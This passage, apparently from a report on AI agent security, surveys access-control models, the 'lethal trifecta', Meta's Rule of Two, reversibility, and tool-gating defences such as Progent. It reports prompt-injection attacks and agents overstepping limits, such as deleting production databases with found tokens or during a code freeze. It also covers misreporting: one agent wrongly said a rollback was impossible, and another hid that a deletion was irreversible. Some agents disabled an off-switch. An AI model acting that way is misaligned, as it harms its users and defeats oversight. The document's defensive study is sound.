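| Bell-LaPadula (secrecy) | The program's level is at least as high as the file's | The file's level is at least as high as the program's |
| Biba (integrity) | The file's level is at least as high as the program's | The program's level is at least as high as the file's |

Bell-LaPadula's read rule stops a program with a low clearance from opening a secret file, which is the fourth channel. Its write rule stops a program working at a secret level from copying what it has read into a public file. Bell and LaPadula included the write rule because a user with the right clearance might run a program with malicious code hidden in it. An agent following planted instructions poses much the same problem.

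The model classifies operations by where information flows. A web request with a secret in its address moves information to a less secret place, so it counts as a write, even if the agent's developer has listed the browser as a read-only tool.

Biba's read rule, the less intuitive one, forbids a trusted program from reading untrustworthy material, because whatever the program reads may affect what it later writes. Biba also described a looser version, the low-water-mark policy, in which the program may read anything but its trust level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. After opening a stranger's email, an agent would be trusted no more than the stranger and could no longer write to the company's accounts. If the clerk who pays suppliers also trusted the agent's answers no more than the stranger's email, the third channel would be mostly closed.

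Neither model suits a general-purpose assistant very well. Bell-LaPadula would prevent an agent working with confidential files from sending a web search to an outside company, and Biba's strict rule would prevent an email assistant from opening email from strangers. Developers therefore look for narrower restrictions that keep some of the protection.

Iyer and Babu's software applies an idea close to Biba's. The agent may read untrusted text, but only trusted steps, such as user confirmation, can supply the authorisation that makes a high-risk tool available. In their tests, this eliminated the high-risk calls that planted instructions were meant to trigger, and the pattern held across seven hosted models. The defence failed when planted text could forge an authorisation. It also does not cover attacks that work through low-risk tools, and Iyer and Babu class reading as low-risk.

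### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025, the software developer Simon Willison gave a simpler test for the theft of data by prompt injection. He calls the following combination the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

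A read-only agent can meet all three conditions if it can read a private mailbox, which strangers can write to, and open web addresses it chooses. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three at once. He distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. He adds that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the agent's way of sending data out, which suggests that the third condition is often the easiest to remove.

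The trifecta covers only stolen data. An attacker who wants an agent to delete files or send abusive messages doesn't need a route out for private information. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, therefore broadens the test. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs;
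- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. Meta would require a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta's examples show what each pair allows, and each pair leaves some risk:

| Properties | Meta's example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Travel assistant that asks before every booking and cannot open addresses it has built itself | Planted text distorts its advice |
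| A and C | Research assistant in a browser with no saved logins | Planted text makes it submit harmful material to websites |
| B and C | Coding agent that reads only from vetted authors | It damages a live system by mistake |

The research assistant has property C partly because it sends requests to arbitrary web addresses. But NIST's grid lists deep research on the web under read-only access. Meta's classification is better for judging the risk of leaks, because it counts a web request as communication.

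Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces a diagram in which Meta labelled every pair of properties "Safe". Willison objected in a November 2025 post that an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change things can cause harm without any private data, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Meta's definition of B partly answers his objection, since it includes sensitive systems as well as private data. But an agent can post spam from a new account without accessing anything sensitive, and Meta lists spam among the threats that the rule doesn't address.

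Meta's Rule of Two also excludes the agent's own mistakes and what Meta considers lower-consequence results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. But an agent that satisfies the rule can still give the clerk paying suppliers a false answer that leads the clerk to pay a fraudster.

The rule applies to one session at a time, but AWS warns that attackers can poison the memory an agent keeps between sessions. If an agent saves a stranger's text on Monday and reads it back on Tuesday, Tuesday's session has an untrustworthy input even if the agent never goes online that day. A developer who starts a new session to satisfy the rule therefore has to treat stored notes as untrusted.

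Bell-LaPadula is stricter than either test. It would forbid an agent that has read confidential data from sending anything to the public, even if no attacker could reach the agent. This makes the agent much less useful, but it also prevents accidental leaks, which the other two tests do not.

### When read-only does mean low risk

A read-only agent is low risk if it meets all of these conditions:

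- The systems it can reach enforce the restriction. A task that involves only reading is not enough, as the Medicare case shows.
- The agent is authorised to read everything it can open, for the task it is doing.
- Everyone who sees its output is entitled to see the material behind it.
- It has nothing confidential to leak, or no way to send it out through web addresses, images, links or stored notes.
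- A wrong answer would cost little, or someone checks it against an independent source before acting.

An assistant that answers questions from a shop's published returns policy can meet all five. Its worst likely error is telling a customer the wrong deadline. If the shop connects it to customers' order histories and lets it read their emails, the assistant is still read-only, but it now has access to private data and takes in text from strangers. Whether it remains low risk depends on where it can send answers and requests.

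## Actions that can and cannot be undone

If an agent overwrites a paragraph in a document, the owner can usually restore the earlier version in seconds, but there is no similar way to undo emailing the document to a competitor. Both actions require more than read-only access, so separating agents that only read from agents that also write does not capture this difference.

Reversibility comes in degrees, so a definition has to set limits. An action is reversible if someone can restore the old state, or reach one that the people affected accept as equivalent, with at least a given probability and within given limits on time and resources. The time limit runs from the action, so it includes however long people take to notice what happened. A file that stays in a recycle bin for 30 days is easy to restore on day 29 but may be gone on day 31. The definition also has to specify who does the restoring,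 because a cloud provider can sometimes recover data that its customer cannot.

### Exact undo, compensation and no remedy

| Kind | Example | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact undo | Restoring the earlier version of a private file | Nothing |
| Compensation | Refunding a payment, or cancelling a ticket for a fee | The fee, the delay and any trouble in between |
| No remedy | Disclosing a secret, or deleting the only copy of a record | The whole harm |

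*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for undoing an action exactly. There must be a full record of the earlier state, whoever restores that state must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. For example, deleting a public post does not exactly undo publishing it if an outsider has read it.

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) use the same three kinds, plus a fourth for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. They prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user wants, no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for it. This follows almost immediately from the definitions, but it is a useful reminder that although a better model may make fewer mistakes, it can't take back an email that has been sent. Zhai and colleagues recommend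 changing the tools instead, for example by adding ways to cancel an action or by leaving irreversible steps until later.

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use through MCP. They judged that 333 change nothing. Of the other 203, they classed 115 as irreversible, 39 as hard to recover from, 18 as compensable and 31 as exactly restorable. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were more severe than the labels.

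A tool's name can also be a poor guide to whether its action can be undone. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three restored text in a rich editor, which allows formatting.

### Relative reachability

Before language-model agents became common, researchers looked for a way to make an agent avoid irreversible changes without listing them all in advance. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is proportional to

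d(s; b) = (1/N) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over all N possible states x

where s is the current state and b is a baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it cannot. The penalty is therefore the average loss of reachable states.

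Suppose a file can be in a folder, in the recycle bin or permanently gone. If the agent does nothing, the file stays in the folder and all three states remain reachable. Moving it to the bin also leaves all three reachable, so the penalty is 0. After a permanent deletion, only "gone" is reachable, and the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3.

An older approach checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the penalty reached its maximum once the agent broke one vase, so it then had no reason to avoid breaking ninety-nine more.

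The choice of baseline also matters. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to stop a person from eating a meal, since eating is irreversible. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and put the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step and following the effects of both into the future.

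### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing,

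Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the task and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Here is the file again, with two auxiliary goals and invented values:

| | Do nothing | Move to bin | Delete permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value attainable for "edit the file" | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Value attainable for "free up disk space" | 10 | 10 | 11 |
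| Penalty | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Task reward for clearing the folder | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adjusted reward, with λ = 0.67 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.63 |

The agent uses the bin. The formula penalises the gain in disk space as well as the loss of the file, because it counts any change in what the agent can achieve. Turner and colleagues chose this because avoiding shutdown would increase an agent's ability to pursue almost any goal, and the penalty would leave it with less to gain from doing so.

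Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds where, for example, an agent could reach its goal faster by pushing a crate into a corner, where it would be stuck. As few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent this. But an agent using the basic version still disabled its own off-switch, because the shutdown was due two steps later and had little effect on a penalty calculated only one step ahead. The researchers propose comparing outcomes several steps ahead.

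### Why neither measure transfers directly

Relative reachability requires summing over a set of states. The states of one file are easy to list, but nobody can list those of a company's computer systems. Attainable utility doesn't require this list, but it does require the Q-values. Turner and colleagues' agent learned these over 6,000 practice episodes in a tiny grid, but an agent cannot learn them by repeatedly deleting a live database.

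Both methods also change the reward that a learning agent maximises. A language model in a harness chooses its next tool call by producing text, and the harness has no reward from which to subtract a penalty. A developer could use the penalty in training or to screen proposed calls, but would still need the numbers to calculate it. Neither method would penalise leaking a secret unless its states or goals included what outsiders know.

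*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the idea by replacing the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusting λ during operation, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. But this guarantee provides little information about how bad each outcome is, and even one undesirable outcome may be too many when the action is irreversible.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a person, rather than learned values, to specify whether and how each tool's effects can be reversed. Software then scores each proposed sequence of calls from 0 to 1 based on its least reversible step, and blocks any sequence that scores below 0.8. In simulated customer-service tasks, this improved the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models did better at airline bookings, but the two strongest did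 worse there, and one of them lost more than half its score in retail. The task score measures task completion, not how much harm the software prevented.

### Snapshots, staged commits and delays

Most practical methods change the systems around the model rather than the model itself. GoEX, an early example from the University of California, Berkeley, combined several of these methods. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to approve it beforehand. Judging afterwards is safe only if they can reverse a bad result or limit the damage.

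A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state. GoEX used the version-control program Git to save files before the agent changed them. Snapshots work well for a private folder but cannot bring back anything that has left it, such as a sent email. Restoring the agent's own memory to an earlier checkpoint doesn't recall the email either, and an agent that has forgotten sending it may send it again.

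With a staged commit, changes remain provisional until a person or program accepts them. GoEX could hold a database transaction open until the user chose to commit or roll back, but other users had to wait in the meantime. The protection depends on the database. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, deleted a table inside an open transaction and then rolled the transaction back. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB had already made the deletion permanent.

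Delaying an irreversible action gives someone time to stop it. If the harness holds every outgoing email for ten minutes, the user can cancel a message during that time, though the delay helps little if nobody checks the queue.

GoEX also prompted the model to write an undo action for each action it took, such as deleting a Slack message it had just posted. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that these undo actions are not guaranteed to work. Their software recorded whether each one had worked, so that the model would be "wrong at most once". One failure may be acceptable for a Slack message, but not for a company's only customer database. Developers who needed more certainty could supply their own tested undo actions.

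For actions that could not be undone, GoEX relied on damage confinement, which meant limiting what the agent could access. For example, a user might let the agent read email but not send it. GoEX released a service's credentials if the user's request contained the service's name, so even a request not to use Slack would presumably have released the Slack credentials.

### How much a backup loses

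Suppose a company backs up its database once a day and adds 200 records an hour. If an agent deletes the database at a random time, the last backup is on average 12 hours old, so the company loses

200 × 12 = 2,400 records

on average, and up to 4,800 if the deletion comes just before the next backup. With hourly backups, the average loss falls to 100.

This assumes someone notices at once. If the agent instead corrupts old records and nobody notices for three days, the last clean backup is on average 84 hours old. Restoring it would discard 16,800 new records, most of them created after the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem with single files, where restoring a whole file erased a colleague's later edit in all eight tests that included one. Software that merged the two versions kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs and left the file unchanged when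 the edits overlapped.

### Databases that agents deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change. By his account, the agent deleted the application's live database anyway. *SNARE* (2026), citing the AI Incident Database, reports the loss of 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company records. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback function restored the data. An agent's statement about whether its action can be undone is therefore weak evidence, even just after the action.

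Kaya and colleagues describe a well-documented case from April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent ran into a credential problem during a task in the company's test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too.

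Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database in nine seconds, erasing three months of reservations. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS got its data back two days later because Railway, the cloud provider, had its own backups. Railway then changed its software to delay deletions.

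Two months earlier, an agent had deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, along with its automated snapshots, while moving the site's infrastructure. The data was recovered a day later from an internal AWS support snapshot. Kaya and colleagues observe that in all three cases, instructions failed to stop the agent and a layer it could not reach saved the data. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club could not reach that layer either, so their own backups would not have been enough.

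Recovery is not always complete. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that an agent running Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a less certain case, in which a show lost months of work on a finished season.

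### Experiments on recovery

Kaya and colleagues then measured how much damage remains after recovery. They first ran scripted mistakes, such as deleting a table, on four database systems without using a model. Without a backup, 68 of the 80 combinations of mistake and system permanently destroyed protected data, but none did with the minimum backup that each vendor recommends. The researchers made each backup just before the mistake and added no records in between, so the test confirms that the vendors' instructions work but doesn't measure losses like the 2,400 records above.

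They then gave small open-weight models tasks with hidden hazards, such as clearing disk space on a nearly full server. These are the results for three of the nine systems, each with its standard settings and 432 trials:

| Database | Trials in which protected data was lost | Trials in which it stayed lost after recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 62 | 0 |
| ClickHouse | 68 | 17* |
| MySQL | 66 | 66 |

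*One of the 432 trials is missing from this count because the researchers could not reproduce it exactly.

The agents did similar amounts of damage in all three systems. Cassandra takes a snapshot before it deletes or empties a table, so every loss there could be reversed. The MySQL figure probably overstates permanent loss, because the researchers had cleared a log that might have allowed recovery on a real server. Across all nine systems, in more than half of the trials with permanent loss, the agent destroyed only a backup copy, often because the task told it to remove everything not on a list. The models were also much weaker than those in commercial agents.

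By default, ClickHouse lets users restore a deleted table for only eight minutes. The researchers attempted recovery within seconds, but a company might take longer. It also may not learn of the damage from the agent. Kaya and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the damaging trials ended without a usable report, usually because the agent had reached its limit on turns.

Changes to a database are also easier to undo than most actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers. Even fewer systems can reverse effects outside the agent, such as a payment.

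### Whether agents recognise irreversible actions

An agent that recognised irreversible actions could stop and ask before taking them. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests this with pairs of scenarios that differ in one feature. In one pair, the user gives the same instruction about a thumbnail image both times, but the deletion is permanent in only one scenario. The model can act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

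All the models asked for approval less often when they were using tools than when they were only judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A developer who tests a model by asking it whether an action needs approval may therefore greatly overestimate how often the model will ask for approval in practice.

The benchmark also shows that agreement with human judgements can mislead. A simple keyword rule agreed with the human annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, yet it changed its decision in only 9 of 48 pairs where an important feature changed.

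*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which the instructions escalated from archiving selected items to a mass deletion. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the deletion without asking, then reported success and did not mention that the deletion was irreversible. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but together with the DelegationBench results, it is a reason to build the pause into the harness rather than rely on the model to ask.

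### When reversible steps add up

A rule that lets an agent take any reversible action without approval can still allow an irreversible loss. Suppose a company has a database and one backup. The company can recover from either deletion alone, by making a new backup from the database or restoring the database from the backup. An agent that deletes both destroys the data, even though each deletion looked reversible at the start.

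Whether an action can be undone depends on the state in which the agent takes it. If a file has two copies, for example, deleting one is reversible, but deleting the other afterwards is not. A fixed label on each tool can't reflect this change, but software that checks the current state before each call would catch it. Relative reachability also accounts for the current state, since it compares what is reachable before and after each step.

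Many changes that are each easy to reverse can be hard to undo together, even if the state is checked at every step. If an agent makes 10,000 small changes and each takes a person two minutes to reverse, the cleanup takes about 333 hours. If each reversal has an independent 99% chance of success, the chance that 100 of them all succeed is about 37%. The limits on cost, time and probability therefore have to apply to the whole task.

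Adding up risk scores can favor irreversible actions. Iyer and Babu's software picks the plan with the lowest total, and by default each reversible change adds 3 points and each irreversible one adds 9. It would therefore choose one irreversible action (9 points) over four reversible ones (12 points) that achieve the same goal. A safer design would cap the total for reversible changes and require separate approval for any irreversible step, so that having fewer steps could not offset a permanent loss.

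## Fixed tool sets compared with shells and code interpreters

Some agents choose from a fixed list of functions, such as one that looks up an order and one that issues a refund. Others have a shell or a code interpreter, which runs whatever program the model writes. A reviewer can go through a fixed list and ask what each function changes, how much harm it could do and whether anyone could undo the change. Shells and code interpreters have no such list, because the model writes new programs as it works.

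Fixed tool sets and shells differ in how well the harness can check operations before executing them, as well as in the number of things an agent might do. An agent that makes 20 calls to ten functions can arrange them in 10²⁰ ways, even before counting different inputs, but each call is one of ten known operations, and the harness can check it before executing it. A single request to a shell can run a program that repeats operations in a loop, chooses between them and passes results from one to the next. That request can set off thousands of operations, some of which may depend on what the program finds while it is running.

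Reading the program before running it doesn't always reveal what it will do. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as whether it ever deletes a file. A checker can still classify many programs correctly, but one that catches every dangerous program must also reject some harmless ones.

### Renaming customer files in three ways

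Suppose a company wants an agent to rename 500 files so that each name is the customer's number. Here are three ways to give it access:

| Access | How the agent does the task | What else it could do |
|---|---|---|
| A function that takes a file and a valid customer number, works in one folder and refuses names already in use | 500 calls | Give files the wrong numbers |
| Three commands: list a folder, read a file, move a file | 500 move commands | Read any file its account can open, move files elsewhere, replace one file with another |
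| A full shell | One short script | Anything its account can do, including deleting files, using stored credentials and sending data over the network |

The function can still cause harm. If the agent is off by one on every number, an employee may later send a customer someone else's file. But a reviewer could predict this from the function's description. The restriction to valid customer numbers also matters, because an agent that could choose any text could copy confidential details into a file name.

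The agent can still destroy data, even though none of its three commands is for deleting. On Unix systems, the move command normally replaces any file that already has the new name. If the agent moved all 500 files to the same name, only the last one moved would remain.

### Why developers prefer code

The full shell is the riskiest of the three and also the most convenient, since one script can replace 500 calls. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this advantage with CodeAct, which has the model act by writing Python. They expected code to help because it supports loops and stored results, can use existing software packages, and is common in training data.

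"Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents" compared code with plain-text commands and with JSON, a structured format often used for function calls, on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools. Code had the highest success rate, or tied for it, with 12 of 17 models. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. On a separate test that needed only one call at a time, the same model did better with JSON (82.7%) than with code (76.7%). This suggests that code helped on the longer tasks because it let the model combine operations, which also makes it impossible to list everything code could do.

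An early result for coding agents favoured specialised tools. *SWE-agent* (2024) gave a model an interface designed for working on software. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) reports that this raised the model's score on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, by 10.7 percentage points over a plain shell. But mini-SWE-agent, a later agent of about 100 lines of code, scored over 74% on a human-checked part of the test with only a shell.

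Yang and colleagues then ran Codex and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with three sets of tools: the default set, a shell without the file-editing tools, and a single tool for executing code. Pass rates differed by less than three percentage points. The single tool was significantly cheaper than the next cheapest set in two of the four combinations of agent and task type, by 24.6% and 19.9%. The cost differences in the other two were not statistically significant.

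The study shows that the number of tools is a poor measure of access. The agent with one tool could do as much as the agent with the full set, and removing the editing tools did not stop an agent with a shell from editing files. All three sets let the agent run arbitrary commands, so the study doesn't show how well an agent would do if it couldn't run code.

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, published in November 2025, also argues for code mainly on the basis of cost. When an agent calls MCP tools directly, the harness usually loads every tool's definition into the model's input, and each result passes through the model too. If an agent copies the transcript of a two-hour meeting from one service to another, the model may have to process an extra 50,000 tokens (the units of text used to measure model use). With code, the agent can load only the definitions it needs and move the transcript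 without passing it through the model. In Anthropic's example, which is an illustration rather than a benchmark, this reduces usage from 150,000 tokens to 2,000.

Keeping data out of the model's input can also protect privacy. Anthropic describes a harness that replaces customers' email addresses with placeholders before the model sees them and restores the real ones when the code passes them to another service. But Anthropic warns that running code written by a model requires a secure environment, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls avoid. Some developers skip MCP altogether. Willison (2025) writes in *Code execution with MCP* that he finds command-line tools and software libraries more effective for coding agents.

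Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested the approach on 119 tasks with 42 simulated tools. Here are the success rates for three open-weight models:

| Model | Direct calls | Code, with notes on what each tool returns | Code, without those notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Code with the notes used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than direct calls, although Gemma's gain in success rate was not statistically significant. Without the notes, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with code than with direct calls, so switching to code may not help developers whose tools are badly documented. In a smaller test with 2,000 tools, Qwen failed all ten tasks with direct calls because the tool definitions did not fit in its input, but it completed nine with code. Rai worked alone and wrote the notes by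 hand, so these results need repeating on real services.

There is less evidence on security. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) identifies 16 classes of attack on agents that use MCP through code. It points out that text in a tool's results or error messages can influence the next program the model writes. In a small pilot, Rai found that planted instructions succeeded in 14.8% of runs with direct tool calls and 9.3% with code, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if the rates were equal, an attacker who took over a code interpreter could usually do more than one who took over a fixed set of tools.

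### Typed wrappers and command allowlists

A typed wrapper is a function that performs one operation, such as renaming a file, and accepts only certain kinds of input. The developer may use a shell inside the wrapper, but the model never writes the command. This restriction fails if the wrapper's inputs are too broad. For example, a wrapper that pastes the model's text into a shell command may let the model run arbitrary shell commands.

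A developer who writes wrappers also has to anticipate what the agent will need. If renaming requires a customer number that appears only in a scanned document, the agent needs another function to read the document. Each missing function is a reason for the developer to add a more general tool.

A command allowlist is quicker to set up because the programs already exist, but a program's name is a poor guide to what the program can do. Many common programs can start other programs or write files, and an allowlist that includes Python lets the agent do almost anything the account can do. Even an allowlist with only "edit project files" and "run the tests" is open-ended, because the agent can write any program into a test and run it.

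Blocking particular commands is weaker still, because an agent can usually get the same effect another way. Telling the model not to use a tool leaves the tool available. Yang and colleagues had no setting to disable Codex's built-in file-patching tool, so they instructed Codex not to use it. Codex still used it in less than 1% of cases. That rate was low enough for an experiment, but planted text might lead a model to ignore the instruction.

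Software can also check each script before it runs. The check in Goel's test made the runs about 208 seconds shorter because the agent made fewer exploratory calls. But the check handled only one known pattern, and Rice's theorem rules out a perfect general checker.

### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal policy language for writing rules about which tool calls an agent may make. A rule can limit a tool's inputs as well as name the tool, for example by allowing the agent to send Slack messages only to Alice. Progent checks every call against the rules and blocks any that no rule allows.

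A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and can propose changes as the task goes on. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. Progent accepts a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing that P did not. A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can be true together, checks this without using a language model. If P′ allows even one new call, the change needs approval.

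Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the policy model proposes access to the tools for reading email and posting messages, and the user approves. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, the policy model limits messages to that account, a change that needs no approval. If an email then contains hidden instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger, following them would require a tool that the policy doesn't allow. Even if the instructions trick the policy model into requesting that tool, the user can refuse.

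Progent cut the success rate of prompt injections from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. But Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests, to imitate a careless user. The low rates therefore reflect how well the model wrote the rules, without the added protection of refusing an expansion. When a person reviewed the rules and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of changes needed approval, which suggests that review would not be too much work.

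Progent doesn't stop attacks that use only the access a task needs, such as a product page that persuades a shopping agent to choose one seller over another. It also doesn't cover false statements in the agent's answers, and a user can approve an expansion by mistake. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make errors when writing them by hand.

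Shell commands are also harder to restrict with rules. A rule can limit who receives a message when the recipient is a separate input, but a shell command is a single piece of text, and many different commands can have the same effect. Rules work better on the functions that code calls, provided the code can't affect anything outside its environment in another way.

### Hiding tools until a task needs them

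Progent judges a call after the model has made it, while Iyer and Babu's software acts earlier, by hiding tools. Each tool comes with a description of what it requires and what it produces, along with its risk level and any authorisation it needs. For a possible sequence of tools π, the software calculates

score(π) = Σ c(t) + λ · Σ r(t), summed over every tool t in π

where c is the cost of using a tool, r is its risk penalty and λ sets how much risk counts. At each step, the software:

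1. finds the sequence with the lowest score that reaches the goal;
2. selects the tools from that sequence that the agent could use next;
3. removes any medium-risk or high-risk tool that lacks its authorisation;
4. if nothing is left, shows the lowest-risk tool that could supply the missing authorisation, such as one that confirms an email's recipient.

If no trusted tool can supply the authorisation, the software shows the agent no risky tools and requests outside help. It therefore never shows the tool for sending email to an agent that has to summarise one.

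Iyer and Babu built a test set called RiskGate, with 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked useful before the agent was authorised to use it. Each of these 80 also had three versions with planted instructions, which makes 240 attack trials per method. For the main comparison, they used a scripted agent that always obeyed planted instructions if it could see the necessary tool:

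| Tools shown to the agent | Tasks completed | Risky tools visible per step | Unauthorised exposures per task | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 26.00 | 76.16 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 100% | 2.66 | 5.51 | 100% |
| Every tool usable at that point | 100% | 1.51 | 3.11 | 75% |
| Next tool on the shortest route | 100% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 25% |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 0.5 | 89% | 0.15 | 0 | 0% |
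| Risk-aware gating, λ = 2 | 100% | 0.18 | 0 | 0% |

Each risky tool that the agent can see at a given step without authorisation counts as one unauthorised exposure. The software removes exactly those tools, so the counts are zero by design. The agent could still finish every task with λ at 2, which is a more informative result. At 0.5, the search tended to select short routes through risky tools. The software then hid those tools, and the agent got stuck. Giving risk too little weight therefore made the agent less useful without making it less safe.

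Most of the improvement over showing every tool came from showing the next tool on the shortest route. Under that method, 25% of attacks still succeeded. These correspond to the 20 of 80 tasks that Iyer and Babu had designed with a risky shortcut, so the figure doesn't measure how common such shortcuts are in practice. Forged authorisations raised the attack success rate under risk-aware gating to 25% as well.

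The method requires a list of each tool's effects, which nobody can write for a shell. A developer could label the shell high-risk and hide it until a user approves it, but the approval would cover everything the shell can do.

Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* recommends revealing tools gradually to make better use of the model's input. Hiding tools this way saves tokens, but an agent that can search the full catalogue can still find any tool in it. A language model that picks the tools can also be manipulated. When Rai added a malicious tool whose description included an instruction to always choose it, one such model selected it in all 39 tasks. The model never selected the tool when Rai used either of two milder descriptions.

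### A shell in an empty container

A shell can still be safer than a carefully designed payment function. Suppose the shell runs in a container with no network connection, credentials or valuable data, and the company deletes the container after each task. The agent can write many different programs, but unless one escapes the container, they can do little except waste computing time. A single call to a function that pays up to $10,000 to any account can lose $10,000, even though the function does only one thing.

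A list of an agent's possible actions is useful, even though a short list can still include dangerous ones. The payment function's description states the most that one call can lose, and the bank can lower that limit. The shell's limit depends on the environment it runs in, so a reviewer has to check what the container holds and what it can reach, and repeat the check whenever someone adds a file, a connection or a software package.

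A container also usually needs some data in it to be useful. To rename the customer files, the agent needs the files, or at least their names and the matching customer numbers. What leaves the container matters too, because a harmless-looking program written inside it can do damage once an employee runs it elsewhere.

The company could give the agent a shell in a container with a copy of the customer folder and no network connection. The agent would write its script there and produce a list of old and new names. A short program outside the container would check that each new name was a unique, valid customer number, then rename the original files. The agent could still match a file to the wrong customer, as it could with the typed function, but it could not delete the originals or send them to anyone.

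## Agents confined to one application and agents that use the whole computer

A computer-use agent can operate any program on the machine, so, as with a shell, nobody can list everything it can do. Many other agents work inside a single application, and their developers often treat this restriction as a safety limit. How much safety it provides depends on what the application can do and whose account the agent uses.

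### Four scopes

Suppose an employee asks an agent to prepare and send a client's invoice. An assistant built into the spreadsheet program can fill in the invoice but can't send it, because the assistant has no email function.

An agent can send email through the email service's application programming interface (API), a set of functions that the service offers to other software. The agent includes a token with each request, and the service checks whether the token covers that request. If the service supports it, the company can issue a token that lets the agent write drafts but not send them.

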